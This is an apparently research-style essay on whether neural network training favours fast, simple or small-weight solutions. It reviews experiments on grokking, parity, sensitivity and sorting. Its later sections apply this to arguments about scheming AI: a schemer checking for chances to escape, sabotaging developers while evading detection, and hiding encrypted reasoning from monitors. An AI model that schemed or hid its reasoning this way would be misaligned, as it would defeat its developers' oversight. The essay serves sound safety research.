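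How long a model computes depends strongly on rewards and penalties, though a habit of long reasoning can carry over to questions where it earns no extra reward. None of these experiments found a consistent preference for brevity once the penalty for length was removed. A weak preference could still exist, because few of the experiments compare short and long solutions that are equally accurate and equally easy to learn.

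## Is the bias toward speed, simplicity or small weights?

Solutions that take few steps tend to differ from slower ones in other ways too. They may have shorter descriptions, need smaller weights or be easier to learn, and any of these could be the real reason training favours them. Researchers can only tell these explanations apart in cases where the explanations predict different outcomes.

### What each explanation predicts

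Training might favour solutions with few serial steps, little total computation, a short description or a small parameter norm. It might also favour solutions with low sensitivity, meaning that the output rarely changes when one part of the input does. Or networks might end up with whichever solution gradient descent finds first. This last explanation is circular if the only evidence that a solution is easy to learn is that networks learned it, so researchers have to measure ease of learning separately, for example by counting the training steps a network needs when only that solution works.

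In this table, "yes" means the explanation predicts the finding, "no" means it predicts the opposite, and a dash means it makes no clear prediction.

| Finding | Few serial steps | Little computation | Short description | Small weights | Low sensitivity | Easy to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many image networks separate the classes at about the same layer, however deep they are | Yes | No | – | Yes | – | – |
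| One-layer networks replace a memorised table with a rule | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Some networks do this while their weights grow | – | – | Yes | No | – | – |
| Networks replace direct recall with two lookups | No | – | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Networks favour the stronger of two features that take equal computation | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Transformers have difficulty learning parity over a whole string without written steps | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
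| Looped models with no penalty on steps drift to the last loop | No | No | – | – | – | – |

Some of these entries are debatable. The image networks get a "no" for computation because their later layers keep pulling the examples within each class closer together after the classes have been separated. Small weights get a "yes" for strong features because a feature twice as strong needs half the weight to have the same effect. The "yes" for small weights on the two lookups assumes that storing fewer facts takes a smaller norm, which nobody measured.

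Low sensitivity is the only explanation without a "no", but in most cases it makes no prediction. More than one explanation could be right. For instance, ease of learning could determine which solution appears first, while weight decay determines which one survives.

### A table against a rule

Addition modulo 113 shows how much the choice of measure matters. A table of all the sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits, but finding an answer takes only one lookup. The alternative is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. Suppose this rule takes 200 bits to write down and 100 steps to run.

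| Cost in bits (lower is better) | Table | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time only (log₂ of the steps) | 0 | 7 |
| Length only | 87,000 | 200 |
| Length plus log time (Levin) | 87,000 | 207 |
| Twice the length plus log time (Schmidhuber) | 174,000 | 407 |

A penalty on time alone favours the table. Every other measure favours the rule by a huge margin, because running 100 times longer adds less than 7 bits. Under Levin's measure, the table would win only if the rule took more than 2^86,000 steps. Storing a + b and b + a as one entry would roughly halve the table, but the rule would still win on the same measures. The table wins when the modulus is small. Modulo 8, it has 64 entries of 3 bits each, or 192 bits, so it is both shorter and faster than a 200-bit rule.

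If the rule takes longer to run than the table, the switch from table to rule in grokking is strong evidence against a preference for speed alone. But in the one-layer networks that grokked, the rule didn't use more layers. The switch also can't show whether training penalises running time at all, because Solomonoff's prior, which ignores time, and Levin's complexity measure, which includes it, both favour the rule. Measuring such a penalty would require two solutions of nearly equal length but different running times.

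A short program can take a long time to run. For example, if a program that scrambles a number by the same method a million times takes 100 bits to write down, its Levin complexity is only about 120 bits. But unless a shortcut exists, a standard transformer has to store the repeated step again in every layer that uses it, so a preference for short descriptions or small weights also works against long serial procedures.

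Looped models break this link because they store the repeated step once. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trained them to repeat a short program more times on larger problems. On tasks such as copying, parity and addition, the looped models handled longer inputs better than the baseline models. The results show that networks can learn short programs that run for a long time, but not that training favours these programs over faster ones of the same length.

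Researchers can also separate an algorithm's description length from its running time by making the inputs larger. Davidovich and Ringel point out that running time usually grows with the input, while description length stays the same.

### Simple functions are common among random networks

The best evidence for a preference for short descriptions comes from untrained networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs can be set in 128 ways, so each function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 such lists. They drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

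If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. Instead, some appeared again and again, and Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions were highly compressible. This fits a theoretical limit on the probability of a function f,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is an estimate of its description length and a and b are constants. However, the common functions also tended to have short logical formulas and low sensitivity, so the experiment doesn't show which of these properties matters.

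Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the strength of this preference for simple functions to test whether it affects trained networks. They used ten-layer networks with tanh, an S-shaped nonlinear function. With small starting weights, these networks are in an ordered regime, where similar inputs give similar outputs. Large starting weights put them in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the preference is weaker.

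They trained networks of both kinds on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than guessing. On simple targets, the ordered networks made far fewer errors than the chaotic ones. The ordered networks usually found functions simpler than the target, while the chaotic networks found more complex ones. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

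The chaotic networks were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But complex functions are so numerous that they dominated anyway. Every extra bit of description doubles the number of functions, so each function's probability must halve with each bit to keep the total probability the same at every level of complexity. The ordered networks came close to this balance.

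All these networks had the same number of layers, so a difference in available depth can't explain the results. But the experiments measured which function each network computes, not how, so a lookup table and a rule that give the same 128 answers count as one function. A preference for simple functions is therefore compatible with a preference for fast methods, slow methods or neither.

The preference also depends on the design of the network. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found that ReLU networks with random weights compute simple functions at any depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rises sharply as depth and weight size increase. Adding residual connections reduced this complexity, which they attribute to the signal bypassing most of the nonlinear functions. In this case, simplicity and shallowness probably have the same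 cause.

They also trained networks to tell whether the sum of several numbers, modulo M, was at most M/2. A smaller M makes the answer alternate more quickly as the sum grows. ReLU networks fitted the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4, but did well on new data only for M = 10. Some networks with other nonlinear functions solved all three versions.

One of their experiments separates simplicity from depth. They trained two-layer networks on images of digits beside a coloured band, where either the digit or the colour was enough to predict the label. When they multiplied the input to each nonlinear function by a small constant, the networks learned the colour more easily. With a medium constant, the networks learned the digit more easily. The constant adds no layers, so the number of serial steps available can't explain the change.

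Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, went further and let a program design the nonlinear functions for each task. They then trained new networks with these functions, keeping the depth and width of a standard transformer. The new networks learned some tasks, such as four-digit addition, two to three times as fast as a standard transformer, and their results varied less between runs. But most of the benefit disappeared on other algorithmic tasks, where many of the new designs did worse than a standard transformer. On ordinary text and code, the gains were small but carried over between datasets. Standard transformers can therefore have difficulty with an algorithm, even a short and fast one, because their nonlinear functions suit it badly.

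### Parity and sensitivity

Parity over a whole string is the clearest example of an algorithm that is short and cheap but hard for transformers to learn. For n bits, it takes n − 1 simple operations, or about log₂ n rounds in parallel. (The transformers that learned it in the automata experiments received the right state after every symbol, which probably helped.)

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute the difficulty to a function's sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change its answer, averaged over all input strings. For 25-bit strings, parity has a sensitivity of 25, because every flip changes the answer. Majority vote has a sensitivity of about 4, and reporting the first bit has a sensitivity of 1.

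Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer computes parity on long enough inputs, even tiny random changes to its weights will change many of its answers. The weights that work are therefore isolated points, which gradient descent is unlikely to reach. They also trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and found that the parity solutions became more fragile as the strings got longer. Fragility increased little when the task was to output the majority bit or the first bit.

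The same preference appeared when several functions fitted the training data. Hahn and Rofin generated random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. On average, the transformers learned functions that were less sensitive than the ones that had produced the data.

A preference for low sensitivity can favour slower solutions. Parity is easier for a model to learn if it takes more serial steps, writing down the running parity after every bit. Each new answer then depends only on the previous answer and one more bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays constant however long the string is. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way, its solution was still robust at a length of around 300.

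Sensitivity is hard to separate from parameter norm. To compute a sensitive function, a transformer needs either large weights or layer normalisation that greatly amplifies small differences. During training on parity, weight decay reduced the weights after the network had solved the task, and the amplification grew to compensate. A small norm therefore doesn't guarantee low sensitivity. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) analyses a transformer with hand-chosen weights, in which functions that combine more bits need both larger weights and a more fragile solution. Trained networks had much smaller weights and much less fragile solutions, so weight size and fragility may be less closely linked in practice.

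Sensitivity also doesn't fully explain which functions are hard to learn. The parity of three particular bits has a sensitivity of 3 in a string of any length, but networks need far more training to find those bits in longer strings.

Hahn and Rofin's theorem is about very long inputs and how solutions are arranged, so it doesn't prove where gradient descent will end up. They speculate that the limit applies to any parallel network of bounded depth.

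### Short programs for transformers

A program's description length depends on the language it is written in, and length in a language designed for transformers might predict what they learn better than length in a general one. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposes that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data, where RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP.

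Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving trained networks longer inputs than they had seen in training. The networks did well on four tasks with short RASP-L programs: counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying a list without repeats. They did badly on three tasks for which the researchers could find no simple program: addition, parity and copying a list with repeats.

These results don't separate short programs from shallow ones. RASP-L has no loops, and each line takes at most one transformer layer, so a short program is also shallow. Zhou and colleagues also designed RASP-L to leave out operations that are hard to learn. Parity, for example, has a simple program in the original RASP but not in RASP-L.

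A related language, C-RASP, might help separate length from depth. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), a C-RASP program of depth k corresponds to a transformer of depth k, while the number of variables determines the width the transformer needs. Researchers could therefore look for programs of equal size but different depth.

One of Zhou and colleagues' experiments does hold the depth fixed. They trained a transformer to check whether 20 bits were all 1, but the last five bits were 1 in every training example. The network learned to check all 20, even though it could have ignored those five, and it got every new example right when one of the last five was 0. A single line of RASP-L searches the whole input for a 0, whereas ignoring five positions takes extra code. The result counts against an earlier proposal that networks combine as few bits as possible, but not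 against a bias toward low sensitivity. A check on all 20 bits almost always outputs no, so its average sensitivity is 1/24 that of a check on the first 15.

Written steps helped only when each step could be computed by a short program. With a suitable format for the running parity, networks trained on strings of up to 40 bits solved strings of 50 bits perfectly. But when the task was to find the most common symbol, written steps that looked natural to people slowed training and made the results worse. Neither fewer nor more steps were consistently better.

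A task may be hard to learn even if a short program can solve it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations together and won't easily find the right one by chance. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that theory based on C-RASP predicts success on a form of parity that transformers struggle with in practice, and suggests that success might require an astronomical number of examples.

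### Sorting with one attention layer or two

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, come close to a direct test of depth. They trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers, a task that a single attention layer can do. When they then removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, while others got almost every sequence wrong, so the networks had learned two different methods.

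When both attention layers had starting weights of the same scale, 26% of the networks used both layers. Raising the scale of the second layer from 0.010 to 0.013 increased this to 100%, and raising the scale of the first layer to 0.012 reduced it to 0%. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a layer with larger starting weights gets larger updates and so develops first.

A general preference for the fewest layers doesn't explain the results from four-layer networks, although the 74% that used one attention layer might suggest a mild preference for shallow solutions. Of 50 four-layer networks that started with equal scales, none relied on a single attention layer, and some needed all four. When the later layers started with smaller weights, 14 of the 50 used only the first.

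Width also mattered. With 256 possible numbers to sort, every network of width 32 that learned the task used both attention layers, and none of width 80 did. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that wider networks can tell similar numbers apart with smaller weights, which training reaches sooner when it starts from small weights. If so, the result reflects a bias toward small weights or ease of learning rather than speed.

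The comparison isn't perfect, because networks that used one attention layer still had two MLP layers and so may not have taken fewer serial steps overall. The one-layer method was also worse, since it failed on runs of consecutive numbers, which were rare in training but become common in longer lists. And Gatmiry and colleagues didn't match the methods on parameter norm.

### A crossed experiment

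Existing experiments distinguish some pairs of explanations but not all. For example, the two-hop results count against a strong preference for few serial steps, but they don't distinguish a preference for short descriptions from one for small weights. The strong-feature experiments don't distinguish a preference for small weights from ease of learning.

A better test would compare solutions that match on parameter norm and description length but differ in serial depth. The two-hop task could provide such solutions. Let r be the number of combined facts in the training data for each single fact. For every single fact, direct recall stores 1 + r facts, while the two-lookup method stores at most 2. At r = 1, far below the 7.2 in the original experiment, the methods tie on storage, but the two-lookup method still takes an extra lookup.

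The number of stored facts is only a rough guide to norm and description length, so researchers would have to measure both. They could train some networks on combined facts with random answers, which only direct recall can fit, and others on so many genuine combinations that they learn two lookups. For each method, they would find the smallest norm that gives equally confident answers and test how far the network can be compressed without losing accuracy. If the two methods had equal norms at one value of r and equal description lengths at another, researchers could strengthen some inputs, which reduces the weights a method needs without changing what it stores.

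The main runs would use values of r above and below the matching point, with and without weight decay. Half of the networks would start with direct recall and half with two lookups, to test whether the method they learned first determines the result.

| If training mainly favours | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Small weights | Networks change method where the norms match | The change weakens or disappears |
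| Short descriptions | Networks change method where the descriptions match | The same |
| Few serial steps | Networks use direct recall well beyond both points | The same |
| Whatever they learned first | Networks keep the method they started with | The same |

The result would also show how much extra storage networks use to avoid a serial step. If networks switched to two lookups only above r = 3, they would be storing up to four facts instead of two to avoid one extra lookup.

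Removing weight decay may not be enough, so some runs should also hold the norm fixed, as Truong and colleagues did. Researchers would also need to confirm by patching that direct recall finishes in fewer layers. Another version could share weights between the upper and lower halves of the network. Two lookups would then need only one copy of each fact, so direct recall would always store more. If networks that started with two lookups still changed to direct recall, a preference for short descriptions couldn't be the reason.

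## Can training be treated as a speed prior in arguments about scheming?

The crossed experiment would measure a preference that some alignment researchers already rely on when they argue that training works against scheming. Their argument has three premises:

1. A schemer has to do computation that other models can skip while doing equally well in training.
2. Training disfavours extra computation.
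3. The effect is large enough to outweigh whatever in training favours schemers.

If all three are true, training disfavours schemers. The evidence so far bears on the second premise.

Supporting the first premise requires saying what the extra computation is. Carlsmith describes three kinds. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. It has to check whether the time has come to escape or take over. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith thinks the first kind is plausibly easy, but that checking could take a lot of thought if developers keep setting traps. Supporting the third premise requires estimating the size of the penalty and of the forces opposing it, such as any advantage schemers have from simpler goals.

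Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways speed could matter. Extra reasoning might take computation away from the task and so lower the reward, or training might favour fast solutions even when they earn no more reward. Only the second is an inductive bias. The first is ordinary selection for good performance, and its strength depends on how much the lost computation would have helped.

### Ten steps out of ten thousand

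Carlsmith makes a rough calculation for a network that has 1,000 layers and performs just under 10,000 serial steps on each input. A schemer would take at least ten steps to decide to play along, and couldn't start on the task until it had decided. It would therefore spend about 0.1% of its computation on scheming.

On the other side, a schemer might save some parameters (weights) because its goal can be simpler. Carlsmith guesses that storing or pointing to a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. He argues that it would be strange if saving 0.0001% of the parameters mattered more than saving 0.1% of the computation. His best guess is that the schemer's speed disadvantage is larger than its simplicity advantage, but both effects could easily be too small to matter. How much room a model has for written reasoning, or how early its developers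 stop training, might matter more.

The 0.1% figure depends on what counts as a step. Ten thousand steps is close to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' limit for the largest Gemma 3 model, but their steps are single operations such as an addition. Ten additions are not enough to reason from a long-term goal to a plan. If each step took a whole layer, ten steps would use 1% of a 1,000-layer network and 17% of a 60-layer one. If each step were as hard as recalling a fact, ten in a row would be about twice as many as GPT-6 Astra can manage without writing anything down. A schemer might then have to store the conclusion, which uses space instead of time.

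A board-game result shows how small the effect on reward could be. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a 2022 forum post, cites a 2021 study by Jones in which a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of games, so the odds of winning matched the ratio of computation. If the same rule held for tiny differences, a player with 0.1% less computation would win 49.975% of games instead of 50%, or one fewer in every 4,000. It would take about four million games for this difference to match the typical random variation in the result. This calculation supports Carlsmith's worry about noise. It doesn't prove that the difference would have no influence, because gradient descent doesn't compare finished players in this way and can add up small effects over a long training run.

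### What Schmidhuber's prior would charge

Percentages of steps and percentages of parameters have no common unit, so comparing them requires an exchange rate. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior supplies one. It divides a program's weight by its running time, so a program that takes 0.1% longer pays

log₂ 1.001 ≈ 0.0014 bits

If a schemer and an honest model started with equal weight, this penalty would change the schemer's odds to 1,000 to 1,001. Under the same prior, the penalty for an extra bit of program length is two bits, about 1,400 times as large when both are measured in bits. A schemer whose program was one bit shorter would therefore have more weight than the honest model unless it took more than four times as long to run.

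This prior therefore reverses the result of Carlsmith's comparison. A millionth of a trillion parameters is a million parameters. If each added one bit to the shortest description of the model, the simpler goal would save two million bits, against a time penalty of 0.0014 bits. The real saving could be far smaller, since Carlsmith's figure is an upper limit and parameters can be compressed. The schemer's extra reasoning also takes code, which could make its program longer overall. Either way, the result would depend almost entirely on program length.

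Other penalties on time give very different answers. In this table, only the first row comes from an established prior, and the rest are invented for comparison:

| Penalty on running time | Cost of going from 10,000 to 10,010 steps | Effect on the schemer's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the time (Levin, Schmidhuber) | 0.0014 bits | 0.1% lower |
| One bit per 1,000 steps | 0.01 bits | 0.7% lower |
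| One bit per step | 10 bits | 1,024 times lower |
| Nothing up to 10,000 steps, then a hard limit | Unlimited | Zero |

People who say that training resembles a speed prior therefore have to specify which one. With an overhead of 0.1%, the speed argument works only if the prior penalises time much more steeply than Schmidhuber's does. A standard network comes closest to the last row, because there is no penalty on time until a computation needs more layers than the network has.

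### Storing a goal or working it out again

Most of the debate took place on alignment forums in 2022. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* states the optimistic position as a conjecture: if a task doesn't require deception, the fastest program that reaches a given level of performance on it isn't deceptive. The post also says it is unclear how directly these notions of speed apply to neural networks.

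Hubinger pointed out that a strong enough penalty on time alone selects a lookup table, which fails on anything outside the table. A usable prior therefore has to favour short descriptions as well, which makes it hard to tell whether an honest model saves enough time to make up for its longer description. Hubinger doubted that a speed prior could solve alignment problems by itself, but thought that more bias towards speed would probably make AI systems safer.

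*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a mixture of the two penalties can work. It compares three imaginary designs that share the same planning ability and the same knowledge of the world:

| Design | Goals it stores | Extra work on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A good stand-in for what training rewards | None |
| Slow schemer | A simpler goal of its own | Work out why to play along, and what training rewards |
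| Fast schemer | Both | Test whether it is still in training |

The fast schemer does worse than the honest design because it stores more and computes more. The slow schemer may have a shorter description than the honest design, so the result depends on whether storing what training rewards takes fewer resources than working it out every time. The author guesses that it does, citing chess programs, where matching a few years of improvements in stored heuristics takes exponentially more computation. The author calls this intuition vague and invites others to test it.

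Under Schmidhuber's prior, the guess is wrong in most cases. Suppose storing the goal makes the honest design's program 100 bits longer, which adds a penalty of 200 bits. A slow schemer that doubles its running time by working the goal out gets a penalty of one bit. It would have to run 2^200 times as long before the honest design won. Levin's milder penalty for length only lowers this to 2^100. This doesn't refute the post, which treats the exchange rate between length and running time as tunable by developers, but the rate has to be far from the one in the original Speed Prior.

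The post proposes restricting how long a model can think. Developers would start with few rounds of computation and add more only if the model couldn't do the task. The honest design should succeed first, because the slow schemer has to do everything the honest one does and more. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* argues that this probably wouldn't work for large models and varied tasks, because it would take too much computation and each increase might be big enough to make several designs possible at once.

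A limit on maximum running time also leaves room for scheming on easy inputs. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, argues that favouring programs that use less computation may keep training from selecting deceptive ones. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* describes Colognese's distinction between penalising the maximum running time and penalising the average. If the hardest input takes 10,000 steps and an easy one takes 2,000, a limit on the maximum leaves 8,000 steps for scheming on the easy input. A penalty on the average counts those steps too. A fixed number of layers in a network limits only the maximum.

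Another objection is that a model with memory can work out its strategy once and look it up afterwards, which spreads the computation over many tasks. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* concedes that there may then be no effective speed prior. Hubinger's other objection is that a model may itself search for methods. The fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest method, because simple methods are often easier to find. Penalising computation time could then favour simple methods and bring back the risk of deception.

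The comparison of designs also assumes that a network has a general planner that training can give any goal. If goals and planning skills develop together as a collection of heuristics, the separate amounts of computation that the comparison assigns to them may not correspond to anything in the network.

### A comment citing three papers

A 2022 forum comment went further and suggested that gradient descent already has a minimal-depth bias. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope probably wrote it, since Pope's roundup of research papers, *QAPR 4 inductive biases*, describes two of the same three papers in similar terms.

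The first paper is Galanti and Galanti (2022), *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks*, an early version of the image-classifier study discussed earlier. According to the comment's summary of it, trained networks mostly ignore the depth they don't need. This is too strong, because the later layers keep compressing the classes and discarding information. If training leaves room for processing that the task doesn't need, it may also leave room for a schemer's reasoning. Weight decay could also explain the result.

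The second is the low-rank paper by Huh and colleagues. The comment cites it as evidence that complex computations have to take short paths, but that doesn't follow from the experiments, as discussed earlier. Pope offers the same idea in the roundup only as a possibility, with a question mark. Even if the idea were right, a decision to scheme might need only low rank, since "play along for now" could be a single signal that later layers use.

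The third is Veit and colleagues' study of residual networks, which found that most of the gradient travels along short paths. This is the most relevant of the three because a long chain of scheming thoughts might receive little training signal, but the same problem would affect any long chain of useful reasoning. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, call it a popular intuition that residual networks behave like many shallower ones, and say that a formal understanding of why depth is so effective is still missing.

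Even if training were shown to be biased against depth, that wouldn't show that it is biased against all computation. Shah and colleagues' networks memorised the exceptions to a simple feature even though a more complex feature was always right. Pope checked whether longer training would change this and found no sign of grokking even after 2.5 million steps with weight decay.

### When limited space acts like a price

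A standard network takes the same time to run however many of its layers it uses. Suppose a task needs 20 of a network's 60 layers, and a schemer needs 10 more to decide how to behave. The schemer finishes in 30 layers and gives the same answer after the same delay as a model that used no layers for scheming.

A schemer may not need the ten extra layers if it can think about its strategy in parallel with the task. Carlsmith mentions this as one reason the 0.1% estimate might not apply, along with recurrent processing and memory. Such parallel work is plausible, since some networks in the arithmetic and planning experiments run many rules at once or explore paths they never use.

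The extra reasoning starts to hurt performance when it competes with the task for layers. If the task could use all 60 layers, using ten of them to decide to scheme makes the answers worse, by an amount that depends on what the last layers contribute. In the formula that Liu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla models, having 999 layers instead of 1,000 would raise the depth-related part of the loss by about 0.12%. That figure is an extrapolation from much shallower models, and it assumes that using a layer for scheming raises the loss as much as removing it would.

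Even when a schemer's planning runs in parallel with its task, it uses neurons and attention heads that are then unavailable for predicting text or solving problems. In a small network already short of width, this could lower performance more than losing a few serial steps would. Training would then penalise scheming because it lowers performance, so this is Carlsmith's first kind of speed cost, not evidence of a built-in preference for speed.

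Weight decay adds a different kind of penalty, which shrinks any circuit that doesn't help the network's outputs, however quickly the circuit runs. A schemer's reasoning might survive because it provides the motive for behaving well in training. But Carlsmith points out that training might store the conclusion "do well in training" directly and then remove the goals that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer. Cleanup after grokking is an example of such removal, but only in small networks. The pressure to remove the goals would come from having to store them, so it would exist even if training didn't penalise extra steps.

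### Where the analogy works best and worst

| Setting | What a little extra reasoning costs | Does training resemble a speed prior? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers charge for every token or loop | A set amount per step | Yes, with a steeper price than Schmidhuber's |
| The model must answer at once, and the task needs all its layers | Worse answers | Partly, but only near the limit |
| The network is much deeper than the task requires | Nothing, or some weight decay | Hardly |
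| The model stores its strategy in weights or memory | Some space and a quick lookup | Hardly |
| The model reasons in writing and developers don't charge for length | Nothing until it reaches the length limit | Hardly |

The first row is the best case for treating training as a speed prior, because developers set the length penalty themselves. But a ten-token thought in a 10,000-token answer adds only 0.1% to that penalty, and answers to the same question can differ in length by much more than that. For the last row, experiments have found no consistent preference for brevity (see the section on variable computation). A model that writes out its scheming also risks a monitor reading it.

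The analogy also works better for kinds of scheming that need more computation. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* finds that if a model hid its reasoning by encrypting it, known techniques would require more than 100 times as much computation. If that applied to serial steps, Carlsmith's ten extra steps would become at least 1,000, or 10% of the 10,000-step budget. Losing that many steps would hurt the performance of a network with little depth to spare. Under Schmidhuber's prior, going from 10,000 steps to 11,000 would still add a penalty of only 0.14 bits.

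Developers can move a system towards the first two rows. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation, making them plan in text that people can read, and setting traps that take more thought to detect. Another proposal in the forum debate is to reward a network for reaching its answer in an early layer. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* objects that a network could still develop deceptive reasoning in its lower layers. All these measures can also make models less useful, and Carlsmith notes that some come close to using less capable models.
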